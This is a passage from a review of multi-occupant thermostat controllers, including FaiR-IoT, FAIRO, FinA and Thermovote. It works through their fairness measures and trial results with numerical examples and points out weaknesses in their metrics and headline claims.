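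This could help a compromise, since people would be slower to make corrections at 22 °C. Both people want a change of 2 °C there, while at 20 or 24 °C one of them wants a change of 4 °C. Linear interpolation between the two figures from Kane and Sharma gives waits of about 26 minutes for a 2 °C change and 17 minutes for a 4 °C change. If the correction rate is inversely proportional to the wait, the rates at 22 °C would be about two-thirds of those in the table. The penalty there would fall from 0.8 to about 0.5, still more than twice the penalty at 20 °C. The compromise would have the lower penalty only if the rates at 22 °C fell below a quarter of those in the table.

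People also differ in which temperatures prompt them to adjust the heating. *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response* (Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues, 2024) sorted thermostat data from 701 homes in Quebec into two groups. On average, people in the "Average" group turned the heating up when the room was at 21.0 °C and down when it was at 22.0 °C, while those in the "Tolerant" group turned it up at 19.2 °C and down at 20.4 °C. If one person of each type shared a room at 20.7 °C, the first might well turn the heating up and the second turn it down.

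In simulations of ten houses, Kaspar and colleagues found that learning controllers reduced overrides for both types. However, each house had its own controller and set-point, so no controller had to suit both types at once. The thermostat data also identify only the house, so two people who keep undoing each other's changes would be indistinguishable from one person who keeps changing the setting back and forth.

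*Genie* (2016), a study of 220 office workers over 21 months, found that most thermostats saw little use. Some occupants misunderstood how the thermostats worked and improvised when they were uncomfortable. An assistant that learns from corrections would learn nothing from someone who put on a coat or brought in a fan. Some faulty thermostats also changed settings without anyone touching them, and a learning system could easily mistake such a change for a correction.

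When feedback is this rare, a single complaint can have a large effect. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in a real home where occupants reported discomfort only three times in 30 days. The first report came on the second day, after the temperature had dropped, and the controller quickly began to give comfort more priority. A cold occupant would want that, but in a home with several people, whoever fills in the survey first could change the temperature for everyone.

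Designers still treat fewer corrections as a sign of success. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025), for example, takes few manual overrides as evidence that its controller has adapted to the occupant. That is a reasonable if imperfect measure for one occupant, but when two people share a home, overrides can also fall because one of them has given up correcting the controller.

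### More people and a stated rule

The 2021 study tested only two occupants, both simulated. It gives no rule for whose preferences should prevail. The home minimises corrections, and who benefits depends on how the occupants behave. Later researchers have built different simulations with more people, but none appears to have repeated the four pairings.

*FAIRO* (2023) simulates three people who share a house with one heating and cooling system. They sleep, relax, do housework and work from home, and each activity has its own preferred set-point. One person keeps to a regular weekly routine, another behaves much more randomly, and the third is somewhere in between. Each person follows their own pattern, so the controller has to handle any conflicts that arise. This setup is closer to a household with fixed working hours and bedtimes, but it leaves out the mutual adjustment that helped A and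 C.

*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* notes that some earlier systems for shared rooms used a fixed procedure, rather than learning from experience, to combine people's preferences and physiological measurements into a consensus temperature. An advantage of a fixed procedure is that anyone can read it and see how much weight it gives each person.

In *Adaptive Multi-User Preference Aggregation Using MORL and Neural User Models*, Kalyanaraman, Khan and colleagues (2026) let the system learn how much weight to give each person. They simulated five users, each with a list of preferred appliance settings, such as temperature and running time. A separate neural network learns each user's preferences from 1,000 artificial examples, and a central controller sets the weights and chooses the weighted average of those preferences. The controller's reward combines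 the group's average satisfaction with a measure of fairness, so the designers at least state what they want the compromise to achieve.

The results are weak. Kalyanaraman and colleagues measure satisfaction by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way. The average similarity between the chosen settings and the users' preferences settled between about 0.23 and 0.33. If there were five users and every pair had a similarity of zero, an equal average of their preferences would score about 0.45 with each user. The learned compromise may therefore be worse than a simple average, unless the simulated users had opposing preferences.

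Cosine similarity is also a poor way to measure a dispute over temperature because it ignores magnitude. If temperature is the only setting and the system uses plain degrees, preferences of 20 °C and 24 °C have a similarity of exactly 1, which would count as perfect agreement.

When users reject a setting, the controller retrains the user model that contributed most to it. This helps if the model was wrong about what the person wanted. But if the two people want different things, even accurate models of both can produce a setting that one of them dislikes. Retraining cannot resolve that conflict, and it might make the retrained model less accurate.

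## Controllers that record who has been left uncomfortable

A compromise can go against the same person every day. Shin, Yus and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings* that the usual ways of combining people's temperature votes (majority, mean, trimmed mean and median) may be unfair to some of them. They proposed a definition of fairness adapted from scheduling, which deals with who gets a shared machine next, and described their study as the first on fairness in this kind of control. Several later controllers record how each person has fared and use this when choosing the next temperature.

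### One learner per person and a mediator

*FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021) gives each person a separate learner. It takes in the person's activity and the indoor temperature, proposes a set-point between 70 and 80 °F (about 21 to 27 °C), and gets its reward from that person's PMV. Because people and heating systems respond at different speeds, a second learner sets how often the first may act and how long the first waits before evaluating the result.

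A mediator then learns how much weight to give each proposal, and the thermostat applies the weighted average. The weights are multiples of 0.2 that add up to 1, which gives 21 combinations for three people. If the proposals are 72, 75 and 78 °F and the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 75.6 °F and the thermostat goes to 76 °F. The mediator sends the applied set-point to each person's learner. Otherwise, the learner would be trained as if its own proposal had produced the comfort that came from a different temperature.

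If the mediator's reward depended only on the group's total comfort, it might do best by serving one person all the time. Elmalaki compares this to the Matthew effect, the sociologists' name for the rich getting richer, and adds a fairness term to the reward:

r = (1 − ζ) W + ζ F

W reflects the change in the group's comfort, and F reflects the change in fairness. The designer sets the balance between them by choosing ζ, a number between 0 and 1.

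### The coefficient of variation

Elmalaki measures fairness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For n people who have received amounts u_h, with mean ū, it is

cv = √[ Σ (u_h − ū)² / (n − 1) ] / ū

The inequality measure is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as the amounts become more unequal. In FaiR-IoT, the amount is each person's average weight so far, with recent weights counting for more.

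Suppose three people have had average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.153, so the coefficient of variation is 0.46. If one person had all the weight, the coefficient would be 1.73, the maximum for three people.

But equal weights do not guarantee equal comfort. If three people prefer 72, 75 and 78 °F, equal weights set the thermostat to 75 °F. The middle person gets the temperature they want, while the other two are each 3 °F away from theirs. The coefficient of variation is 0 for the weights but 0.87 for the gaps of 3, 0 and 3 °F. A controller that always used the unweighted average would be perfectly fair by Elmalaki's measure, even if the same person was in the middle every day.

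### The smart-house experiment

Elmalaki simulated a house in winter with three occupants over five working days. The first occupant exercises before leaving for work, the second gets up later and does not exercise, and the third spends more time at home.

Without the fairness term, the mediator ended up giving all the weight to the third person. A search through every combination of weights confirmed that this gave the best comfort score for the group. Elmalaki attributes this to the third person being at home the longest, so that pleasing that person adds the most to the total. Favouring one person makes sense while the others are out, but with these weights the mediator also ignored the other two when they were at home.

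With ζ at 0.5, the mediator kept switching among six combinations of weights. One gave all the weight to the second person, one gave it all to the third, and two gave 0.8 to the first. The coefficient of variation fell by a factor of about 30. Much of the fairness therefore came from letting different people dominate at different times. Comfort no longer reached its maximum, and one of the six combinations had been among the two worst for the group.

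This improvement and a reported 40 to 60 per cent gain in performance both come from the tests in the house, although the abstract presents them as results from both the house and a system that warns drivers of collisions. The driving tests adapted the warnings to one simulated driver at a time, so they involved no conflict between people.

The gain in performance is also weak evidence about the mediator, because it comes from comparing the adaptive controller with thermostats fixed at 70 °F and 76 °F. The controller beat one by 59 per cent and the other by 42 per cent. A comparison with the plain average of the three proposals would have been more informative. For this test, Elmalaki treats any PMV between −1 and +1 as acceptable, a band twice as wide as the usual one.

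### A running record of satisfied steps

FaiR-IoT records how much influence each person has had. *FAIRO*, by Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, instead records how often the applied temperature suited each person.

Each person's record is a pair of numbers, u for unsatisfied steps and v for satisfied ones. At each six-minute step, the controller compares the applied set-point with the one the person wants. If they are within 2.5 °F (about 1.4 °C) of each other, it adds 0.01 to v, and otherwise it adds 0.01 to u. It then rescales the pair so that u² + v² = 1. The ratio of u to v shows the mix of unsatisfied and satisfied steps.

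The controller compares two records by their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they are at right angles. Each person's score is the mean similarity between their record and everyone else's. The person with the lowest score has been treated most differently from the others, so the controller switches to that person's sub-policy, a small neural network that can raise, lower or keep their weight in the average. The sub-policy runs until someone else has the lowest score.

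This example uses invented records to show one update. Suppose A is relaxing, B is working from home and C is asleep, and the controller starts with equal weights. Their desired set-points average 68.7 °F, which is close enough only for B.

| Person | Desired set-point | Gap | Old record (u, v) | New record (u, v) | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 °F | 8.3 °F | (0.600, 0.800) | (0.606, 0.795) | 0.980 |
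| B | 67 °F | 1.7 °F | (0.600, 0.800) | (0.595, 0.804) | 0.978 |
| C | 62 °F | 6.7 °F | (0.800, 0.600) | (0.804, 0.595) | 0.959 |

For A, the controller adds 0.01 to the first number in u to get (0.61, 0.80), then divides both numbers by the new length, 1.006. C has the lowest similarity score, so C's sub-policy takes over. If the sub-policy adds 0.05 to C's weight and the controller rescales all three weights to add up to 1, C's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.365 and the set-point drops to 68.3 °F. With changes of this size, the set-point would take about two hours to come within C's range, even if C's sub-policy remained active the whole time.

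(The published formula for the similarity score divides by the number of people. The reported scores, which are close to 1, fit division by the number of other people, as in the table.)

The rescaling also makes earlier discomfort count for less over time. Each new step reduces the influence of all earlier ones by a little under 1 per cent. At the satisfaction levels in the published test, an uncomfortable hour has half its influence left after about nine and a half hours and about a sixth after a day. The controller can make up for a cold morning in the evening, but it gives almost no credit to someone who was cold all last week.

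### What the smart-home test found

Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki ran their three-person house for 15,000 steps, or 62.5 days, with each person in a separate room. The desired set-point was 62 °F for sleeping, 67 °F for working from home, 72 °F for housework and 77 °F for relaxing (about 17, 19, 22 and 25 °C).

The evaluation compared FAIRO with the plain average, with turn-taking, which applies each person's desired set-point for one step in rotation, and with a single network without separate sub-policies. FAIRO needed about 10,000 steps to settle, so people would live with a controller that is still learning for roughly six weeks. The table shows the average share of satisfied steps from step 12,000 onwards.

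| Method | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Turn-taking | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Single network, three inputs | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Single network, four inputs | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

FAIRO treated the three rooms almost identically, and all of them did better than under the plain average. But turn-taking satisfied every room more often than FAIRO satisfied any of them. The worst-served room under turn-taking had a share of 0.70, while the best-served room under FAIRO had 0.65.

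The satisfied share does not reflect how far off the temperature is. A gap of 3 °F counts the same as one of 15 °F, which someone relaxing experiences whenever it is a sleeper's turn. PMV depends on the size of the gap, and using it reverses the ranking. Average PMV in each room was nearly the same under the three methods, but PMV varied most under turn-taking and least under the plain average. If the values follow the bell curves fitted to them, people were within the usual comfort band most often under the plain average, less often under FAIRO and least often under turn-taking.

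The 35.36 per cent improvement in fairness claimed in FAIRO's abstract is an average across the house, a shared water supply and a virtual-reality classroom. In each case, Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki counted how often each person had the highest similarity score and measured how evenly that position was shared. The figure for the house alone is 43.35 per cent, but neither number measures how much more comfortable anyone was.

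The 2024 conference version of *FAIRO* also compares it with FaiR-IoT by the coefficient of variation of the weights. FAIRO scored about 0.15 and FaiR-IoT more than 0.6. The plain average would have scored 0, so this comparison has the same weakness as FaiR-IoT's own test. FaiR-IoT's score also suggests that its fairness depends heavily on the household, because a 30-fold fall from the maximum of 1.73 would have left it below 0.06 in Elmalaki's original house.

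### Equal discomfort counts as equal treatment

If all three people are satisfied at every step, their records all approach (0, 1), and every similarity score approaches 1. The scores also approach 1 if nobody is ever satisfied, because the records then all approach (1, 0), so FAIRO's fairness goal does not distinguish between the two cases.

The sub-policies can also reduce inequality by making someone worse off. A person who has been satisfied much more often than the others has the lowest similarity score, and the sub-policy can then lower their weight until their record is closer to everyone else's.

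The other half of the reward is meant to protect comfort. For the person whose sub-policy is in charge, it is

R = ζ F + (1 − ζ) P, where P = 0.2 × (satisfied share) + 0.8 × (PMV score)

The PMV score is high when the person is within the comfort band. With ζ at 0.5, as in the test, two outcomes with equally similar records get the same F, but the more comfortable one gets a higher utility term, P. P therefore steers the controller away from outcomes that leave everyone uncomfortable when it can find a more comfortable one.

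It does not rule out shared misery, because enough extra similarity can make up for lost comfort. F includes a bonus for increasing similarity, and a change of just over 0.001 in one step is worth 0.125 in the reward, while the difference between never and always being satisfied is worth only about 0.1. Most of the protection against shared misery must therefore come from the PMV score. As printed, the formula gives the bonus when similarity falls, which is presumably a sign error.

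*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes definitions of fairness that include a separate efficiency condition, which requires the system to choose one solution over another if everyone prefers it. Without that condition, giving nothing to everybody could rank as highly as giving everybody something. The condition would reject FAIRO's outcome in favour of turn-taking if people cared only about how often they were satisfied, but it might not if they also minded large swings in temperature.

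Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki present ζ as a way for designers to choose between fairness and utility. However, the smart-home results all use ζ = 0.5, so they do not show how much comfort a household would give up for each gain in fairness. At ζ = 1, the utility term would disappear, and the reward would not discourage the controller from making everyone equally uncomfortable.

### Sharing out the discomfort

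Zhao and Elmalaki (2023), in *FinA*, recognise that a controller could equalise discomfort by raising everyone's to the same level, which they call a "trivial solution". FinA records discomfort as the gap between the applied and desired temperatures, so being 10 °F off counts for more than being 3 °F off. It chooses the temperature by solving an optimisation problem at each step, so it does not need weeks of training.

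They tried five ways of stating that problem. One uses only the current step and minimises the spread of people's discomfort plus a penalty for its average, to exclude the trivial solution. Another applies the worst-off rule over time by adding each person's current discomfort to their accumulated discomfort from the last 100 steps (ten hours) and minimising the largest total.

Suppose one person wants 67 °F and has an accumulated discomfort of 2, and another wants 77 °F and has an accumulated discomfort of 4. The rule sets the temperature to 73 °F rather than the midpoint of 72 °F. The first person is then 6 °F off and the second 4 °F off, so both totals come to 8. Making everyone less comfortable would raise the largest total, so it counts as a worse outcome under this rule.

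A third version minimises the variation in people's accumulated discomfort relative to the average (the coefficient of variation), and has no term for the overall level of discomfort. When no discomfort has accumulated yet, this rule can give absurd results. If three people want 62, 67 and 72 °F, a setting of 67 °F leaves gaps of 5, 0 and 5, with a coefficient of 0.87. Heating the house to 80 °F leaves gaps of 18, 13 and 8, but the coefficient falls to 0.38 because the differences between people are smaller relative to the average gap. The remaining two versions are mixtures.

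Zhao and Elmalaki tested all five in the same house and with the same kinds of people as FAIRO, for 3,000 steps, or about 12 days. The first column of numbers gives the coefficient of variation of accumulated discomfort, where 0 means everyone accumulated the same amount. The second gives a fairness index for how often people were satisfied, where 1 means everyone was satisfied equally often.

| Method | Variation in discomfort | Evenness of satisfaction |
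|---|---|---|
| Current spread plus average | 0.026 | 0.994 |
| Smallest worst total | 0.004 | 0.994 |
| Current spread and average, with history | 0.038 | 0.870 |
| Least relative variation | 0.027 | 0.929 |
| Least relative variation plus worst total | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| Plain average | 0.157 | 0.868 |
| Turn-taking | 0.160 | 0.984 |

Minimising the worst total did at least as well as every other method on both measures. The rule that minimised relative variation did not overheat the house in this test, and it kept accumulated discomfort lower than the other versions did. It shared out discomfort much more evenly than turn-taking, but satisfaction less evenly. This can happen because two people can have the same total discomfort while one is always 3 °F off, and so never satisfied, and the other is usually comfortable but occasionally 15 °F off.

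As before, turn-taking had the highest overall satisfaction but left people more than 10 °F from their desired temperature in a notable number of steps.

FinA's headline improvement of 66.7 per cent over FaiR-IoT comes from comparing two different quantities. FinA's figure of about 0.20 is the variation in people's discomfort, while FaiR-IoT's figure of more than 0.6 is the variation in their weights, so the comparison cannot show which controller treats people more equally.

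Zhao and Elmalaki draw on social psychology to argue that people may forgive some discomfort if it is brief or if others share it. Their simulation doesn't model this forgiveness, so the test doesn't show whether a household would be any more content if its members shared the cold equally.

### Records of past treatment in later systems

*OccuReward* (2026) uses a large language model to guide the design of a building controller's reward, to promote equity between demographic groups. It builds its occupant profiles from a database of thermal comfort surveys and uses the CityLearn simulator. Equity between groups is a different aim from FAIRO's, because a controller could serve older and younger people equally well on average and still leave the same flatmate cold every evening.

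Researchers have also applied the idea of recording past treatment to language models shared by groups with different opinions. *PluralLLM* (2025) learned these groups' preferences without collecting their raw data in one place. Its fairness index stayed close to 1, about the same as with centralised training.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) built on that work by adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model had served it so far. It reports better results for the worst-served groups with no loss overall. *APPA* (2026) used a similar method to train three small language models. The worst-served group's score was up to 28 per cent higher than under plain averaging, and in most tests the overall score was higher than under the worst-off rule. *APPA* aims to help neglected groups without harming those already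 well served, whereas FAIRO may lower the weight of someone who has been unusually comfortable.

### The controller has to know what each person wants

FaiR-IoT, FAIRO and FinA all need a desired set-point for each person. FaiR-IoT learns it from the PMV, but a real thermostat would not normally have all the inputs needed to calculate the PMV. FAIRO and FinA take it from a separate module that they assume is correct.

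In the tests of FAIRO and FinA, a person's desired set-point depends only on their activity. Two people doing the same thing therefore want the same temperature, and conflicts arise only when their schedules differ. The tests do not include people like the two who share a room and prefer 20 °C and 24 °C whatever they are doing.

A real controller would have to infer what each person wants, and any mistake would make its records wrong. Suppose someone wants 77 °F but the controller has learned 72 °F. At 72 °F the person is cold, but the controller records them as satisfied at every step. It may then lower their weight because its records show that they have had more than their share. The records would be just as misleading if someone deliberately gave the wrong set-point.

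*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* notes that nearly all studies of reinforcement learning for thermal comfort rely on population-level comfort models, simulated votes or data about whole buildings. The tests of FaiR-IoT, FAIRO and FinA used only simulated people, who could not tell the controller if its record of their comfort was wrong.

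## Trials with real people in shared rooms

Real occupants can report discomfort that doesn't appear in a controller's records. Few trials have tested a controller that must choose one temperature for several people sharing a room, and those trials are small. The most detailed comparison of rules for choosing the temperature had four participants and lasted three days. The longest trial ran for five months in one university laboratory.

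### One comfort score for four people

In *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) put two men and two women in their twenties in the kitchen and living room of a test apartment in Seoul. Cameras estimated each person's clothing and activity, and the controller used 12 sensors along the walls to estimate the air temperature at each seat. From these estimates it calculated a PMV for each person and combined the four into a group PMV. It then chose the set-point, between 22 and 26 °C, that should bring the group PMV closest to zero.

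Kim and colleagues compared three formulas for the group PMV:

- The median is the middle value or, with four people, the average of the middle two.
- The weighted average gives a weight of 1 to anyone with a PMV between −1 and +1. Anyone outside that range gets a weight equal to their PMV squared.
- The deviation-based formula adds the average distance from the median to the median itself. If m is the median, the group PMV is m + (1/n) Σ |PMV_h − m|.

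The choice of formula can determine whether the room gets warmer or cooler. In one scenario, the four people had average PMVs of −2.02, −0.48, −0.16 and 0.16 after ten minutes of heating at 23 °C. The formulas give three different results for these values.

| Formula | Calculation | Group PMV | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | (−0.48 − 0.16) / 2 | −0.32 | A little more heat |
| Weighted average | Weight of 4.08 for the coldest person, 1 for each of the others | −1.23 | Much more heat |
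| Deviation-based | −0.32 + 0.63 | 0.31 | Less heat |

The weighted average gives the coldest person 58 per cent of the total weight. The deviation-based formula instead lowers the set-point whenever people disagree, because the average distance is never negative and so makes the group seem warmer than the median. That helps if the person furthest from the others is too hot, but here that person is cold, and a lower set-point makes them less comfortable.

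Kim and colleagues chose this correction because people often feel comfortable in winter at a PMV slightly below neutral. The participants' votes support this reasoning, since people with a PMV between −2 and −1 often voted only −1, and people with a PMV above 0.5 often voted +2. But if the PMV is too low for everyone, a fixed correction would be simpler. The deviation-based formula makes no correction when four people have the same PMV, however wrong it is.

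### What the four people reported

Kim and colleagues told the participants what to wear and whether to sit or stand in each of four scenarios, and ran every scenario once with each formula. Participants voted on the seven-point scale every two minutes. The 12 runs lasted 40 minutes each and produced 909 votes. The analysis uses the 697 votes cast after the controller began to adjust the temperature.

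Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of neutral votes, then the percentage of votes within one point of neutral. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest PMV after the first ten minutes.

| Scenario | PMV spread | Median | Weighted average | Deviation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.93 | 67.5 / 85.0 | 30.0 / 57.5 | 63.6 / 100 |
| B | 1.75 | 65.0 / 97.5 | 70.5 / 95.5 | 31.8 / 93.2 |
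| C | 1.43 | 54.5 / 86.4 | 58.9 / 93.2 | 61.4 / 100 |
| D | 2.18 | 52.3 / 95.5 | 65.0 / 100 | 54.5 / 100 |
| Mean | | 59.8 / 91.1 | 56.1 / 86.5 | 52.8 / 98.3 |

The participants differed most in scenarios A and D. In both, the deviation-based formula kept every vote within one point of neutral. The weighted average had by far the worst result in A but the most neutral votes in D. On average, the median did best if only neutral votes count as comfortable, and the deviation-based formula did best if votes of −1 and +1 also count.

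Scenario C suggests that these rankings are unreliable. All three formulas gave 26 °C there, so the participants should have felt much the same each time. Yet the share of neutral votes varied by about 7 percentage points, and the share within one point of neutral by about 14. The formulas' overall averages differ by no more than that.

The time of day also affected the results, because the building had stored heat by the afternoon and some runs began warm. The weighted average gave 26 °C, the highest set-point available, in every run, so in practice it worked like a fixed thermostat. In Scenario A the room reached 26.8 °C under this formula, and most participants voted above 1.5. The exception was the person sitting still in light clothes, whose low PMV had done most to raise the set-point.

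In Scenario D, the coldest person ended at almost the same PMV under both formulas, −1.49 with the weighted average and −1.55 with the median. Kim and colleagues emphasise the larger rise under the weighted average, but most of the difference came from a colder start (−2.28, against −1.74 with the median). At home, someone this cold could put on a jumper, which would help more than either formula did.

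Apart from a few individual cases, the results are percentages of everyone's votes combined, so a quarter of votes on the cold side could mean that one person was cold all the time or that all four were cold some of the time. The trial also had no run with an ordinary fixed set-point, so it does not show whether any of the formulas improved on one.

### Letting the occupants vote

A controller can avoid much of the PMV's error by asking people how they feel. *Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) tested this with 39 people in an administrative office and a graduate laboratory at the University of California, Merced. Participants voted from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot) through a phone application or website. Every ten minutes, the controller averaged the votes and used the result to correct the PMV. If the PMV was 0 but the average vote was −1, the controller looked for the temperature at which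 the PMV would be +1.

The average included everyone who had voted that day, and anyone who had not voted in the current ten minutes counted as neutral. Erickson and Cerpa justified this by observing that people seldom report comfort but are eager to report discomfort.

This gives more influence to people who keep voting. Suppose ten people have voted today and three of them are cold. If all three vote −2 in the same ten minutes, the average is −0.6. If only one of them votes again in the next ten minutes, the average is −0.2, even though the other two are still just as cold. Someone who voted at nine and left at noon also still counts as neutral all afternoon. Some participants voted every 15 minutes throughout the first week, which gave them far more influence than a colleague who voted once and waited.

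The study began with a week at fixed set-points of 22.2 or 23.3 °C, depending on the room. In the second week, the controller followed a schedule learned from the first week's votes, and for the next three weeks it responded to votes as they came in. In the office, the share of people who were at least somewhat satisfied rose from 25 per cent in the first week to 67 per cent in the second, and to 100 per cent with live voting. In the laboratory, where live voting ran for five months, the share rose from zero to 80 per cent.

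Some of that improvement may come from people having influence over the temperature. In the laboratory, more people were satisfied than felt thermally neutral, and Erickson and Cerpa cite earlier research in which people who felt in control were more satisfied. Being asked to vote was clearly not enough alone, since participants also voted during the first week, when their votes had no effect on the temperature. A second week at the fixed set-points would have helped to separate the effect of voting from the effect of changing winter weather.

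### Who lost out in the laboratory

The laboratory is the harder test because its occupants disagreed from the start. Under the fixed set-point, almost half felt cold or cool and the rest felt on the warm side.

| | Cold | Cool | Slightly cool | Neutral | Slightly warm | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set-point | 23% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| After five months of voting | 19% | 11% | 16% | 38% | 11% | 5% | 0% |

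Voting eliminated the most extreme discomfort from heat but barely reduced the most extreme discomfort from cold. This fits the change in temperature, since the laboratory was on average 3.3 °F (1.8 °C) cooler than before in the week that Erickson and Cerpa used to measure energy. Cooling a room that is too hot for half its occupants and too cold for the other half will help the first group more, although some of the people who were too cold may have moved or dressed more warmly.

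The results of the same survey are better in the paper's text, with 53 per cent neutral and 6 per cent cold. These figures contradict the table, so the number of people who stayed cold is uncertain.

The votes also don't show whether the same people stayed cold throughout, because Erickson and Cerpa stored them without names or other identifiers to protect privacy. The final satisfaction figures fit a group of 15 in which one person was somewhat dissatisfied and two were neutral, but that person cannot be linked to any votes. A controller with this design could never compensate someone who keeps losing, because it could not recognise them.

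### The energy saving

Energy use under live voting was 10.1 per cent lower than Erickson and Cerpa estimated for the fixed set-points on similar days. The office became 2.1 °F (1.2 °C) warmer and the laboratory cooler, so the rooms were closer in temperature and less heat passed between them through the walls. The cooler laboratory would also have needed less heating in winter.

The energy saving therefore depended on how these people voted. If everyone had been too cold, the same controller would have turned up the heating throughout the building and probably used more energy.

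In a more recent 30-day home trial, described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, the learning controller saved about 21 per cent, but the interval around that estimate runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. A conventional predictive controller saved about 18 per cent, and the trial could not establish which saved more. Besides the three discomfort reports, the only comfort measure is the predicted share of dissatisfied people, averaged over time. It is calculated from assumed clothing and activity levels, so it cannot show how comfortable one person in the home was compared with another.

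### Remembering who lost the vote

Unlike *Thermovote*, the fair method in *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings* keeps a record of how each person has fared. Shin and colleagues define a person's loss as the distance between their vote and the value the controller adopts for the room. Extra loss is that loss minus the group's average, so it is positive for anyone who fared worse than average. By their definition, a method is fair if everyone's running total of extra loss stays within a fixed limit however many meetings take place. Their controller tries all seven values on the scale and picks the one that keeps the largest imbalance as small as possible.

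Suppose five people vote −3 and one votes +3.

| Method | Adopted value | Loss for each of the five | Loss for the sixth | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | −3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | −2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Fair method | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Under the mean, the sixth person's extra loss is 5 − 10/6, or about 3.3, per meeting, which adds up to 100 after 30 meetings. The fair method keeps this extra loss at zero. Compared with majority voting, it halves the sixth person's loss but triples the total loss. The other five people, who got exactly what they asked for under majority voting, end up three points away from it.

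The tests used simulated votes, but one took people's movements from five days of Wi-Fi records for 1,065 devices in a real university building. When nine in ten people preferred the cold, average discomfort was higher under the fair method (0.11) than under majority voting (0.06), but the largest accumulated extra loss was lower, at 3 compared with 7.5. When preferences were evenly split, the plain mean had a slightly lower largest loss than the fair method, at 2.83 compared with 3. People in that building rarely stayed together in large groups, so the fair method had few chances to make up for earlier losses.

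### Learning without asking

Voting takes effort, and people may not know which temperature suits them. In a survey, Erickson and Cerpa asked participants what temperature they found comfortable and compared the answers with the temperatures at which they were actually comfortable. The typical error was 3.8 °F (about 2 °C). In the home trial, the second and third reports of discomfort both came when the room was at 18 °C, the temperature the person had asked for, so a controller that relied on stated preferences would have recorded this person as satisfied.

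Laftchiev, Romeres and Nikovski (2021), in *Personalizing Individual Comfort in the Group Setting*, inferred preferences from thermostat corrections in an open-plan office in Japan. They trained a small neural network for each worker. Its four hidden units correspond to the limits of the worker's comfort zone, beyond which conditions are too cold, too hot, too dry or too humid. The zone initially covered all the conditions seen in the office. Each correction marked the current conditions as uncomfortable for that worker, and further training shrank the zone until it excluded those conditions. The method ignored the temperature the worker had asked for, since that might also be uncomfortable.

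A second pair of networks learned how the set-points of the heating and cooling units related to the temperatures around the room. The controller could then choose the combination of set-points that brought each desk closest to its occupant's desired temperature. On data from the office, the average difference between desk temperature and desired temperature was within 0.5 °C.

The same researchers simplified the comfort model in a follow-up with 18 workers, *Dynamic Thermal Comfort Optimization for Groups*. They had found strong resistance to surveys, especially in Japan, and that workers reacted to temperature but hardly at all to humidity. The new model therefore represented each person only by a range of comfortable temperatures. If the range starts at 18 to 30 °C and the person turns the heating up at 22 °C, the lower limit becomes 22 °C. If they later ask for cooling at 27 °C, the upper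 limit becomes 27 °C. The expected best temperature is the midpoint, 24.5 °C.

This version also let people change seats, and the temperature at their desks differed from the desired temperature by 0.85 °C on average. In both results, the desired temperature was inferred by the model. The results do not show whether the workers felt more comfortable, and neither figure alone gives the improvement over a fixed set-point.

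The average distance from people's desired temperatures can also be small when one person is far from theirs. In a group of 18, an average of 0.5 °C could mean that 17 people are 0.3 °C away and one is almost 4 °C away. The follow-up gives a standard deviation of 0.12 °C. If this describes differences between workers, nobody was far from the average, but if it describes differences between seating plans, one worker could still have been far from it.

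### When comfort ranges overlap

Laftchiev and colleagues merged workers' comfortable temperature ranges when two overlapped, keeping only the part that both shared. This reduced 18 ranges to four. The average comfortable temperature across the four, weighted by the number of people in each, was 26 °C.

The order in which ranges are combined could affect the result. Suppose three people are comfortable at 20 to 24 °C, 23 to 26 °C and 25 to 28 °C. Combining the first two ranges leaves 23 to 24 °C, which does not overlap with the third. Combining the last two leaves 25 to 26 °C, which does not overlap with the first. The person left out would have one-third of the weight in the average, while the other two together would have two-thirds.

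The method assumes that anyone who was uncomfortable would have changed the thermostat. It therefore gives a worker who never touches the thermostat the widest possible range, which overlaps with everyone else's, and puts that worker in whichever group comes first. In an office where people dislike even being asked about their comfort, some may also be reluctant to change a temperature they share with colleagues, even if they are uncomfortable.

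*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) trains a separate comfort model for each participant and uses the predictions to guide a reinforcement learning controller, but it tests the controller with proxy interventions that stand in for real changes to a room.

### Using different parts of the room

The temperature in a shared room varies from place to place. In the Seoul apartment, Kim and colleagues calculated the PMV at every point in the room, assuming the same clothing and activity throughout. With the heating at 26 °C, the PMVs ranged from −1.06 to 0.20. In Scenario C, two participants who were dressed alike and sitting still had PMVs of −0.78 and −1.46, apparently because of where they sat.

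Choosing where people sit is therefore a cheap way to reduce conflict. If one person's PMV would be 0.7 lower than another's in the same seat, moving the first person to a spot where PMVs are 0.7 higher gives both the same PMV. Laftchiev and colleagues suggest seating people with similar preferences together, so that each heating unit serves a group that largely agrees. Their method averages the temperatures wanted by people near the same sensor, so two people who share a desk and want 20 and 24 °C would still get 22 °C.

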